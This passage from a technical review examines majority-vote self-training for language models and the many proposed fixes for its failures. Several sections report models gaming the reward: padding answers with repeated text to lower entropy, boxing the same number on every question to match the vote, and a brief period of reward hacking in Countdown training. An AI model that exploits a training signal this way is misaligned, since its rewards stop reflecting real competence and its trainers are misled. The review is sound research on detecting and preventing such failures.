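On mathematics, He and colleagues found that rewards for low entropy made the model pad its responses with repeated text, because predictable tokens lower the average entropy. Of the five rewards they compared, majority voting was one of the two that degraded most slowly. A vote counts only final answers, so repeating phrases does not raise the reward in the same way.

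Variety alone is not a reliable sign that training is going well. In the comparison by Rahman and colleagues, the Llama model's responses were more varied than the Qwen model's, but Llama improved less. When the researchers counted only responses whose reasoning supported the answer, Llama was no longer more varied. In mathematics, science and graph puzzles, the model that kept the widest range of sound reasoning generalised best.

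### Why one answer can satisfy every question

The majority-vote reward compares a response only with other responses to the same question. If a model answers each question correctly in 70% of its samples, its average reward is 0.7. A model that answers "1" to every question always matches the majority, so it earns a reward of 1, the same as a model that is always correct. With gold labels, it would earn a reward only on the few questions whose correct answer is 1.

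An entrenched model that gives each question its own fixed answer also earns full reward, so the reward alone does not explain why a model would settle on a single answer for all of them. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a single answer is easier to learn. A large training set keeps supplying questions on which the model's samples still disagree. Solving them all consistently is hard, but boxing the same number every time earns full reward on any question, including those the model has not seen.

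Their run on the DAPO problems fits this explanation. Accuracy on held-out tests peaked at 400 to 600 updates, and when it fell, the training reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. The run included a KL penalty, but its weight of 0.001 was evidently too low to keep the model close to its starting point. When the researchers read the outputs afterwards, they found what looked like random tokens followed by nearly the same final answer to every question. The same thing happened on the easier MATH problems after more than two passes through the training set.

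A model can still reason correctly after it collapses. Rahman and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with a majority-vote reward, improved for a while and then collapsed after 500 steps. In an example from science training at step 846, a model worked out the correct answer but wrote 0 in the answer box, and the vote counted only the 0. Benchmarks that score only the box can therefore overstate how much a collapsed model has forgotten.

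The earlier example of a model that answered "1" to almost everything comes from *Don't Peek at the Answer*, which argues mathematically that this outcome is inevitable. Rewards strengthen whichever answer is ahead, and because the model uses the same weights for every question, strengthening an answer to one question makes it more likely on others. But some runs on small question sets never collapse, so this mechanism must lead to collapse only under certain conditions.

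### From early gains to collapse

He and colleagues tracked the decline by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems, once with majority votes and once with gold labels. At first, the majority-vote run matched or beat the gold-label run on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Later, its test scores fell while its reward kept rising, and reward accuracy dropped from about 0.80 to about 0.48.

Entrenchment alone could produce a drop of that size. Suppose 30% of the pseudo-labels are correct throughout. On the other questions, the popular wrong answer starts with a 25% share and the correct answer with 4%, so 71% of the rewards there are right and overall reward accuracy is 0.80. If the wrong answer's share then rises to 74% and the correct answer vanishes, reward accuracy falls to 0.48 because most of the lucky hits have disappeared, even though no label has changed.

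In this example, reward accuracy could not fall below 30%, the fraction of correct labels. It can approach zero only if correct majority answers become wrong, which the sharpening theorem assumes does not happen.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, observed majorities getting worse in this way. They trained three Qwen3 models on mathematics using majority votes as labels, and label accuracy declined steadily before performance fell sharply. When they used gold labels to leave out every question with a wrong majority label, performance stayed stable. They conclude that wrong labels are the main cause of collapse. The experiment supports this less firmly than it seems to, because it also removes each question as soon as the model starts giving it a common wrong answer, which would interrupt a collapse whatever its cause.

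Changing the training settings mostly changed when the decline came. In the experiments by He and colleagues:

- Using a whole batch of 64 questions for one update was the most stable choice. Splitting the batch into 64 updates of one question each caused collapse within 20 steps, because the later updates relied on votes from a model that had since changed.
- With 32 responses per question, the model collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16 within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for one pass through the data, about 270 steps.
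- A KL penalty with a weight of 0.005 delayed the decline by about 40 steps.

Even the most stable settings collapsed at roughly 1,000 steps. A larger group of responses identifies the model's most common answer more reliably, so larger groups should have delayed collapse if unlucky votes had been the main cause.

### The number of training questions

The size of the question set made a much clearer difference. He and colleagues trained the same model on random subsets of the DAPO problems, ranging from 32 to 16,384 questions. Every run lasted 600 updates of 32 questions each, or 19,200 questions counting repeats. The model therefore trained on each question 600 times with the smallest subset, but on most questions only once or twice with the largest.

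Training on 32 or 128 questions remained stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. In repeat runs with 32, 128 and 512 questions, using three random seeds, the model never collapsed with 32 questions and always did with 512. With 32, its samples soon agreed almost completely, but accuracy on the training questions stayed high. Similarly, test-time training on the 40 problems of an AMC test remained stable, while training on the full DAPO set led to collapse.

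A more extreme test used 32 DAPO questions on which the model's majority answer over 64 samples was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. Training used eight samples per question. At most one or two labels were right in a few early steps, and none were right after 100 steps. The model became consistently wrong on these questions, yet its score rose by roughly two points on AIME 2024 and four on AMC.

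The proposed explanation is that the model can memorise a small set of 32 answers, right or wrong, without changing how it handles other questions. After 600 updates on 32 randomly chosen questions, the model's KL divergence from the starting model was 0.057, about half the value with 512 questions.

Memorising wrong answers would explain why the other scores did not fall, but not why they rose. He et al. suggest that sharpening carries over to questions where the model's confidence and correctness already agree. To test this, they trained the model separately on each of six questions for which the highest-reward response was mostly wrong, and its greedy answers to two other questions changed from wrong to right.

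Those two questions were the ones that had changed from wrong to right in the 25 single-question runs, so a general increase in confidence was already likely to correct them. The result shows that sharpening can spread from one question to another, but not how often it helps. The gains on AIME and AMC could also have come from better formatting or from the training algorithm, since the experiment had no random-reward or format-only control.

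### Why more questions can cause collapse

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a mathematical explanation for the effect of dataset size. Imagine N yes-or-no questions. The model's log-odds of answering yes to question i are

zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

Here, uᵢ affects only question i, while v affects every question with a strength set by λ. In a language model, v could represent a general preference for a particular number in the answer box.

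Suppose half of the questions lean towards yes and half towards no. Their effects on v nearly cancel, but chance leaves a slight bias, say towards yes. The bias makes the yes-leaning questions more one-sided and the no-leaning questions more even. With three samples per question, the average push towards the leading answer is

F = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the leading answer's probability. This push grows until p reaches 79% and then shrinks. Below 79%, the yes-leaning questions therefore push harder than before and the no-leaning ones push less, so the bias grows. Above 79%, the effect reverses and the bias fades.

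The model collapses if the bias grows large enough to overturn the half of the questions that lean "no" before the questions settle on their own answers. With N questions, each receives only 1/N of the training, so the time it needs to settle is proportional to N. All the questions update the shared bias, so its growth rate does not depend on N. A larger question set therefore gives the bias more time to grow before the answers settle.

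Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of questions, which is approximately

N = 2.6 / (λ² ln[F*/F])

where F is the push at the start of training, F* is its maximum of 0.096, and the constant 2.6 comes from simulations. If the leading answers start at 62% and λ is 0.1, the formula gives about 500 questions, and the simulated threshold was 536. If they start at 75%, it gives about 10,000, and above 79% no number of questions causes collapse. The first figure resembles the threshold for real models, but only because of the value chosen for λ.

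The prediction about starting confidence agrees with a result from He and colleagues. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning started with lower entropy than the corresponding base model. Its reward accuracy stayed above 0.8 throughout training, while the base model's reward accuracy fell nearly to zero by step 200.

The two papers appear to conflict on the effect of the number of responses. In Ding's simulations, larger groups of responses raised the critical number of questions, which should make training safer, but in the language-model runs they made collapse happen sooner. Both can be true if the question set is already well above the critical size, because larger groups also strengthen each push and so speed up the process.

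Ding also trained a small Transformer, the type of network behind language models, to judge whether the first three of six digits had a larger sum than the last three. A version designed so that no change could push all its answers the same way never collapsed. When Ding added a shared bias, collapse returned, and it became more frequent as the bias grew stronger. This is good evidence that a shared direction can cause collapse. However, measurements taken before training correctly predicted whether collapse would occur in only 71% of conditions, no better than always predicting collapse.

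### Sharpening and shared learning

The sharpening theorem explains why the training reward rises, why rare answers disappear and why most single-question runs ended with the answer they started with. It does not explain why training on many questions can correct wrong majorities, as it did in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

The theorem also cannot explain how TTRL beats the starting model's vote. He and colleagues themselves confirmed this gain. When they took 1,024 samples per question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vote was right 50.8% of the time, while single responses after TTRL were right 68.1% of the time. They describe the test as AIME 2024, but the trained model's score matches the one Zuo and colleagues reported for AMC.

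The theorem also doesn't explain collapse onto a single answer for all questions, since it predicts that each question keeps its own answer. Both the corrections and the collapse can happen only if training on one question changes the answers to others. Because the model uses the same weights for every question, training can spread either a sound method of solving problems or a tendency to give 0 as the boxed answer.

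Ding's theory includes a second kind of influence between questions, which protects against collapse. Making the model more certain of its answer to one question can make it more certain of the answers it already favours on others, so that those answers settle before a common bias takes over. If this effect is strong enough, collapse does not occur however many questions are used, although the effect weakened during training in some of the small networks. It differs from the corrections that Wilson and colleagues observed because it increases the model's certainty without making its answers more correct.

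Their account, in which unrelated errors in a batch cancel while errors in a common direction add up, is compatible with a later collapse, because a push towards the same answer on every question is clearly an error in a common direction. Wilson and colleagues found almost no such error, but their runs lasted at most 26 steps, whereas the collapses on large question sets usually took hundreds. A larger batch averages out more unrelated errors in each update, while a larger question set delays the point at which each question settles.

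### The model collapse step

He et al. propose measuring a model's prior knowledge, meaning how well its initial confidence matches correctness, by how long the model takes to collapse. They train it with majority votes and record the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1%, the model collapse step. A model whose preferred answers are usually right should take longer to collapse and gain more from ordinary training with gold labels.

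They tested this on seven models. The table compares each model's collapse step with its gain on AIME 2024 after one pass through the DAPO problems with gold labels. The last column shows a common alternative predictor, the difference between pass@256 and pass@1 before training.

| Model | Model collapse step | Gain with gold labels (points) | pass@256 minus pass@1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 34 | 0.4 | 6.7 |
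| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 160 | 4.0 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 221 | 4.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 245 | 6.7 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 280 | 7.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 383 | 17.1 | 56.7 |

Ranking the models by collapse step gives the same order as ranking them by gain, apart from one tie. Ranking them by pass@k difference gives roughly the same order but misplaces some neighbouring models. The collapse step's advantage is small, given that the comparison covers seven models, five of them from one family, and 30 test problems. The Qwen2.5 models may also have seen the AIME 2024 problems in training, in which case the measure partly reflects memorised answers.

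With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the method took 1.19 billion tokens to test all seven models, compared with 6.66 billion for full training, and the ranking stayed roughly the same.

The paper also says that the measure needs no gold labels, but that is true only of the training, because reward accuracy cannot be computed without an answer key. A researcher without one could watch for the point at which all the samples agree, but a model entrenched in its errors also reaches that point.

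Other runs in the paper fit the ranking less well. In a separate comparison, the 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model was more stable than the general model of the same size, the reverse of their order in the table. Size also had no consistent effect. Qwen3-1.7B-Base lasted longer than the 4-billion-parameter version but not as long as the 8-billion-parameter one.

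## Ways to correct or replace the vote

The many proposed repairs for majority-vote training can be sorted by whether they add information that the model's own votes lack. Changing how training uses the votes can delay collapse or limit the damage from unlucky samples, but it does not remove population-majority bias, where the model's most common answer is wrong. Correcting that bias takes evidence from outside the votes, such as a calculation, a proof or a person who knows the answer.

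### Early stopping, easier questions and frozen labels

The simplest fix is to stop training before accuracy falls, using the small labelled validation set that Shafayat and colleagues suggested. This uses outside information only to decide when to stop and does not correct the pseudo-labels. The set must be large enough to show a decline. With one response to each of 100 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a small drop would be hard to distinguish from noise.

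Wang, Wang and colleagues score the last checkpoint of every run instead of the best one, because in practice nobody knows when a decline will begin. Under this rule, TTRL collapsed before the end of the run in three of their 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

Training on easier questions makes the early majorities more reliable. Shafayat and colleagues restricted training to the easiest DAPO problems, which held off the collapse they had seen on the full set. This fits Ding's theory, in which a model that starts confident enough in its leading answers does not collapse. The size of the majority can indicate a question's difficulty, so this approach doesn't need labels. But the model gets no practice on the questions it most needs to learn.

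Shafayat and colleagues found that frozen labels, which come from a single vote before training, gave about the same accuracy as fresh votes and made training more stable. Training is probably more stable because the labels stay fixed when the model drifts. For example, a model that starts answering "1" to everything gets no reward on a question whose frozen label is 1/2.

Frozen labels slow learning. In an October 2026 comparison by Wilson and colleagues, they delivered only about two thirds as much of the gold update as fresh labels. The researchers therefore recommend labelling with the current model and drawing new, varied questions, so that the errors remain unrelated to each other. However, their runs ended long before collapse usually begins, so they did not test how well frozen labels protect against it. Refreshing the labels every few hundred steps would be a compromise, though wrong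 labels would still stay wrong between refreshes.

### Using the votes more cautiously

Another group of methods keeps the fresh votes but changes how strongly they affect training. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses all the answers instead of only the most frequent one, weights each according to its frequency, and penalises responses to questions with low agreement. In the biscuit example, 9/8 would keep some influence alongside 1/2. If a question drew ten different answers, training would mostly push the model away from all of them. The largest reported gain in pass@1 was 140.7% on AIME 2025. This gain is relative, so a rise from 5% to about 12% would produce it.

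Rewarding every answer by its frequency may match the gold update less closely than the majority vote does. Wilson and colleagues tested a simpler version, which picks one response at random and rewards every response that shares its answer, so on average it also rewards answers in proportion to their frequency. Its corrected cosine with the gold update was 0.961, compared with 0.997 for the majority vote, because it favours common answers on every question, including those where the majority is right. The difference is small, and Yu and colleagues' method has other components that could offset it.

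*Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes EVOL-RL, a method designed to preserve variety. Responses that agree with the majority always score higher than those that don't, but within each group, a response scores higher if its reasoning differs from the others'. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 16.4% on AIME 2025 after EVOL-RL training on the unlabelled AIME 2024 problems, compared with 4.6% after TTRL.

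Wang, Wang and colleagues' method, PC-Dr.DPO, takes smaller steps when the vote is fragile. It trains on pairs of responses, one that gives the chosen answer and one that does not. For each pair, let ν be the probability with which the model already prefers the first response. The method weights the pairs for a question in proportion to

ν^(1/β), where β = β₀ × (vote share of the leading answer)

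and β₀ is a constant. A low vote share makes β small, which shifts the weight towards pairs that the model already ranks as the label suggests. Those pairs have little left to teach, so the update shrinks. Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν at 0.8 and 0.4, and β₀ is 1. The upper limit on the size of the update is proportional to the weighted average of 1 − ν, which is 0.33 when the leading answer has 90% of the votes and 0.24 when it has 30%.

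PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three competing methods in 24 of the 30 combinations. Of those 24, it won 18, tied four, and collapsed along with every other method in two. Excluding models that TTRL ruined, its largest gain over TTRL was on the mathematics questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, where a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 64.7% with PC-Dr.DPO and 46.0% with TTRL.

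### Why a decisive wrong majority survives

Suppose 29 of 32 responses give the same wrong answer and the other three are correct. A method that uses vote share to measure difficulty would classify this question as easy. Freezing the label would make the error permanent. Frequency weighting would give the wrong answer 91% of the influence, and the penalty for low agreement would not apply. The novelty reward would favour the most original of the 29 wrong solutions. PC-Dr.DPO would take nearly its largest step, because the vote looks stable.

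PC-Dr.DPO stores the responses to a question when they all agree. If a later majority gives a different answer, it leaves out the new preference pairs and makes the stored responses more likely again. This prevents a model from forgetting correct answers, and removing this rule lowered a Llama model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. But if the stored answer is wrong and the new majority is right, the rule trains the model back toward the wrong answer.

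Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TRUER*, measured how well a vote-based filter works. They took 92,160 responses from a training run on MATH-500 problems, with 32 responses per question, and checked which ones a majority vote would wrongly reward. Keeping only questions on which the leading answer had at least 24 votes removed 87.6% of these false rewards. It also removed 22.8% of the correct rewards and more than half of the response groups that could have changed the model. The filter left 496 false rewards, all for wrong answers with at least three quarters of the votes.

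### Checking responses with a program

Liao and colleagues weight the votes by running code. A second language model reads each response and turns its calculations into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the response's final answer, the response gets five votes instead of one. The answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label, and the rest of the training follows TTRL.

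For example, suppose 9/8 leads 1/2 by four responses to three in the biscuit problem. If two of the responses that give 1/2 pass the check and none of the others do, 1/2 wins by eleven votes to four.

The check improved on TTRL in all 15 combinations of five small models and three benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy rose from 15.8% to 20.8% on AIME 2024, a gain of one and a half problems, and from 73.0% to 74.6% on MATH-500. Half of the AIME gain came from having a second model read the responses, which raised accuracy to 18.3% without running any code.

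The checker was unreliable. Fewer than 40% of the responses it approved were correct, and its reported accuracy and recall imply that it approved about half of the correct responses and a little over a fifth of the wrong ones. It is still useful for weighting votes. If approved responses get five votes and unapproved ones get one, a correct response gets about three votes on average and a wrong one about two. A correct answer can therefore beat a single wrong answer with about 38% of the responses, provided the checker's mistakes are not concentrated on that wrong answer. Discarding every unapproved response worked less well than giving approved ones extra votes, since it would remove about half of the correct responses.

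A program built from a response's own calculations can catch arithmetic slips but may repeat a misunderstanding of the problem. If a response finds the cyclist's average speed by averaging 10 and 30, the program will also return 20, and the wrong answer will pass the check. This may be why the check changed the winning answer on only 5.4% of the AIME problems, although Liao and colleagues found that the majority answer was wrong on 73% of them.

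Logic puzzles allow a more complete check. In a knights-and-knaves puzzle, knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. Suppose A says that B is a knave, and B says that A and B are of different kinds. The checker writes both statements as logical constraints, and a solver program finds the only assignment that satisfies them, in which A is a knave and B is a knight. On such puzzles, TTRL lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%.

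Checking takes extra computation but can reduce the number of responses needed. With 64 responses per question, checking used 61% more tokens than TTRL. With 16, it used 60% fewer and still scored 20.0% on AIME. Letting the model run code while solving the problems, without changing the majority vote, lowered accuracy.

### Requiring a proof of the majority answer

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, use the vote only to nominate an answer. A response can earn the full reward only if Lean, a system that checks every step of a formal proof, accepts a proof of that answer. Each question goes through four steps:

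1. Draw eight responses and find the most frequent final answer.
2. Translate the question and this answer into a formal statement, and search for a proof.
3. If Lean accepts a proof, give a reward of 1 to the responses with this answer and 0 to the rest.
4. If there is no accepted proof, use a fallback reward called ResZero.

Checking only the leading answer saves compute, because proof search takes a lot of it and a hard question can produce eight different answers. But a correct answer in the minority never gets a proof.

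The fallback is necessary because a failed proof search says little about the answer. The answer may be wrong, but the translation may also have failed or the search may have run out of time. Rewarding the majority anyway would bring back the original problem, while giving every response zero would teach the model nothing. The fallback instead compares the responses outside the majority with each other. Let α be the majority's share of the responses. For a response outside the majority, let z be the fraction of the other minority responses that give the same answer, and let z̄ be the average of z over the minority. The rewards are

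minority response: α(z − z̄) + cα²

majority response: −cα + cα²

where c is 0.01 in the experiments. The rewards add up to zero. Suppose the proof search fails for the ten biscuit responses. The table shows the result, with advantages divided by the standard deviation as in GRPO.

| Final answer | Responses | Fallback reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 4 | −0.002 | −0.05 |
| 9/8 | 3 | +0.055 | +1.19 |
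| 2/3 | 2 | −0.025 | −0.54 |
| 5/12 | 1 | −0.105 | −2.27 |

The fallback is in effect a second vote among the answers that lost the first one. It helps if the correct answer came second, but here it promotes 9/8, and it reduces the probability of the rarest answer the most. If the correct answer to a hard question appeared only once, the fallback would make it less likely. Chen, Fu and colleagues describe the fallback as a penalty on the unverified answer, but it does little to either encourage or discourage the majority answer. If every response gives the same wrong answer, all the rewards are zero, so training neither corrects the error nor reinforces it.

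Chen, Fu and colleagues trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table shows average accuracy over nine tests, five in mathematics and four covering programming, instruction following and general knowledge.

| Model | Majority vote (%) | Proof and fallback (%) | Gold labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 32.6 | 35.4 | 35.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 30.9 | 31.9 | 31.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.4 | 43.9 | 43.9 |

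The proof-based reward did worse than gold labels on the hardest mathematics, which the averages do not show. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.8% on AIME 2024 with the proof-based reward and 18.3% with gold labels. Gold labels can reward a correct answer that appears in only one response, which may explain the gap. However, averaged over the mathematics tests, pass@k was 1.6 to 4.1 points higher with the proof-based reward than with gold labels.

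The fallback mattered less for the largest model. When Chen, Fu and colleagues gave every response zero after a failed proof instead of using the fallback, Qwen2.5-7B's average fell by 0.7 points to 43.2%, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base's fell by 1.9 points to 33.5%. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's gain over majority voting therefore came from the proofs.

Another variant rewarded the majority answer when the proof failed, and Qwen2.5-7B averaged only 34.2% with it. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute this to rewarding answers that had just failed verification. But a rule that rewards the majority answer whether the proof succeeds or fails is the same as plain majority voting, which averaged 41.4% in the same comparison. Unless the two runs differed in some other way, the seven-point gap is variation between runs with the same reward, perhaps because collapse began at different times. The smaller differences between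 methods are therefore uncertain.

A checked proof doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because Lean checks only the formal statement, which may not match the original question. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the procedure accepted were correct, and it accepted 88.0% of the correct answers. When a language model judged the answers instead, 75.9% of those it accepted were correct, and it accepted 96.1% of the correct ones.

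### Buying labels for some questions

People can supply gold labels for a fraction of the questions while the model trains. Wang, Lu and colleagues allowed gold labels for 20% of the questions in their experiments. Choosing those questions at random barely helped, because majority votes still supplied the labels for the other 80%, including wrong ones. Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 32.0% across six mathematics tests with TTRL and 32.2% when gold labels were added at random. Training on the gold labels alone worked better than mixing them with majority labels.

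A label is worth most where it would change the training signal most. Wang, Lu and colleagues measure this with the corrective advantage gap. If A is the list of advantages that the gold label would give the responses to a question and Ã is the list from the majority label, the gap is

‖A − Ã‖

which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. If the majority is right, the gap is zero. Take the earlier example of ten responses in which three share a wrong answer, one is correct and six are scattered errors. The gap is 4.9. If none of the ten were correct, a gold label would only cancel the false rewards, and the gap would be 3.2. The measure therefore favours questions on which the model can find the correct answer but votes for another.

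Computing the gap requires the gold label, so the method, called CARE, predicts the gap with two small neural networks. Their inputs are the model's internal activations, the response lengths and the vote distribution. The first network estimates whether the majority is right, and CARE keeps the majority labels for the questions that look most reliable. The second selects which of the remaining questions are worth buying labels for, and training skips the others. Each purchased label is also used to train the two networks.

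| Model | TTRL (%) | 20% purchased labels (%) | All gold labels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 23.2 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 32.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |

Training with 20% of the labels closed 55% to 88% of the gap between TTRL and full supervision. With 40% of the labels, the smallest model matched full supervision. Wang, Lu and colleagues define their goal as the accuracy of the best checkpoint in a run, and finding that checkpoint would require some labelled questions beyond that 20%.

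### Learning from other questions when majorities mislead

Shen and colleagues use labels from one set of questions to correct votes on another. They train a second language model, called a rectifier, to read a solution and score it from 0 to 9, giving extra weight in training to wrong majority answers and correct minority answers. The rectifier then stays fixed while the main model trains on unlabelled questions. If the leading answer scores at least 5, it becomes the label. Otherwise, the rectifier scores the runner-up, and if that fails too, the main model gets no reward for that question.

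One main model had a labelled set of 130 MATH-500 questions and then trained on the other 370. One of those 370 was to find the smallest integer x for which √(x − 1)/(x − 2) is defined. The answer is 1, but the model tended to answer 3. After TTRL, which used the vote alone, all 32 of its samples gave 3. With the rectifier, which rejected 3 and accepted 1 on three occasions during training, 24 of the 32 gave 1.

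Such corrections were rare, and the rectifier mainly left doubtful questions out. On the 92,160 responses described earlier, it reduced false rewards from 4,012 to 1,081. It changed a wrong label to the correct one on 48 visits to a question, withheld the reward from a wrong majority on 357 visits, and withheld it from a correct majority on 99.

Accuracy was higher than with TTRL in all nine combinations of models, rectifiers and tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained most on one AMC test, rising from 49.5% to 60.2%. The evidence that the labels caused the gains is weaker. On the same test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 56.1% with TTRL, 59.4% with a trained 4-billion-parameter rectifier, and 59.2% with a copy of that rectifier that had not been trained on the labelled questions. Nearly all of that gain came from having a larger model read the solutions. On AIME 2024, training the same rectifier added 1.8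 points.

The comparison also depends on computing time. The rectifier nearly tripled the computing time for Qwen3-1.7B on the AMC problems, and TTRL reached 59.1% when Shen and colleagues ran it for the same amount of time. The advantage for the Llama model remained in the same test, because extra TTRL training lowered that model's score to 47.5%.

### When a model can check its own work

Methods in which a model checks its own responses are borderline cases. They use no outside evidence, but reading a solution can reveal a faulty step that counting final answers would miss. Whether this helps depends on how much easier it is to check a solution than to produce one.

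In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 give 46 as 25 + 3 × 7. With four numbers, a player can write up to 7,680 expressions, counting equivalent ones separately, but checking one takes only a few operations and confirming that it uses the right numbers. He and colleagues trained two models on Countdown using the models' own checks as the reward. Both reached higher accuracy on validation questions than with a reward based on the model's existing preferences. Training also recovered after a period of reward hacking.

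Checking an answer is also easier than finding one when the problem is a sudoku, an equation whose solution can be substituted back in, or a number to factor. The question gives the conditions that a correct answer must meet, but a vote on final answers doesn't test them. Many competition problems can't be checked this way. If the answer to a counting problem is 204, for example, the checker has to solve the problem again or follow every step of the reasoning.

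For such problems, *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains one model as both solver and checker. The model answers a question 32 times, then judges some of the solutions that reached the majority answer. The question stays in the training batch only if the model approves more than half of the solutions it judged. To train the checker, the method treats solutions with the majority answer as correct and one with the least common answer as incorrect. The model also learns to revise solutions it has rejected.

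The checker's training labels thus come from the same vote it is supposed to correct. This can still work because the checker learns from many questions. If most majority answers are right and the wrong ones have little in common, the checker can learn signs of faulty reasoning that help it catch errors even when the majority is wrong. But if the same misconception produces wrong majority answers on many questions, the checker learns to approve it.

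In Pan and colleagues' experiment with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, label accuracy rose from 75% to 88% during training, but stayed near 70% with TTRL. Their method drops suspicious questions instead of relabelling them, so some of this rise may come from keeping easier questions. The trained model's first answers averaged 36.9% over four tests, compared with 33.1% after TTRL. It scored 38.7% after checking and revising its answers, but the revision gave it a second attempt.

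The checker was least accurate where wrong majorities are most common. For Qwen2.5-7B, its judgements were right 86.5% of the time on MATH-500, where 76.8% of first answers were correct, so it did better than approving everything. On AIME 2024, where only 14.6% of first answers were correct, rejecting everything would have been right about 85% of the time. The checker was right 58.8% of the time, so it must have approved many wrong solutions.

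*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) found that training a model to check its answers also made it better at solving problems, but training it to solve problems did not improve its checking. A stronger solver may therefore still need separate training before its own checks are worth using as a reward.

### Agreement between different models

Voting across several models adds information only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. Suppose two models each give the correct answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. If that wrong answer differs between the models, pooling equal numbers of samples gives the correct answer 40% of the votes and each wrong answer 25%, so the correct answer wins even though it would lose a vote within either model alone. If the models share the same wrong answer, it still gets 50% and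 wins. The overlap in errors can be large, as with the nine leading models that were equivalent to only about two independent judges. Adding a model from a different developer is probably more useful than adding a larger version of the same model, but overlapping training data limits the benefit.

### Costs and remaining failures

The published scores can't be used to rank these methods because the experiments start from different baselines. Chen, Fu and colleagues and Pan and colleagues both trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH problems with majority votes, but the first group measured 59.6% on MATH-500 and the second 65.1%. Chen, Fu and colleagues' full method reached 66.4%, only 1.3 points above Pan and colleagues' baseline. One difference between the experiments is that the first group took each majority vote over eight responses per question and the second over 64.

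| Repair | Information beyond the vote | Main cost | Where it applies | Remaining failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | accuracy on a few labelled questions | a validation set | tasks with comparable answers | wrong labels remain |
| Easier questions | none | less practice on hard questions | tasks with comparable answers | confident errors look easy |
| Frozen labels | none | slower learning | tasks with comparable answers | wrong labels never change |
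| Frequency weights, novelty rewards, smaller steps | none | little extra computation | tasks with comparable answers | decisive wrong majorities |
| Program checks | results of running code | 61% more tokens with 64 responses | calculations and logic puzzles | misread questions, weak checkers |
| Formal proof | a proof of the leading answer | translation and proof search for each question | mathematics that Lean can express | faulty translations, missing proofs |
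| Purchased labels | gold labels for some questions | people's time during training | questions that people can answer | errors on unlabelled questions |
| Rectifier | labels from other questions, often a stronger model | 24% more time per update in one run, plus the rectifier's training | questions similar to the labelled ones | many errors removed but not corrected |
| Self-checking | the model's reading of its own solutions | additional responses for checking | tasks that are easier to check than to solve | misconceptions shared by solver and checker |
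| Several models | other models' answers | running every model | tasks with comparable answers | errors the models share |
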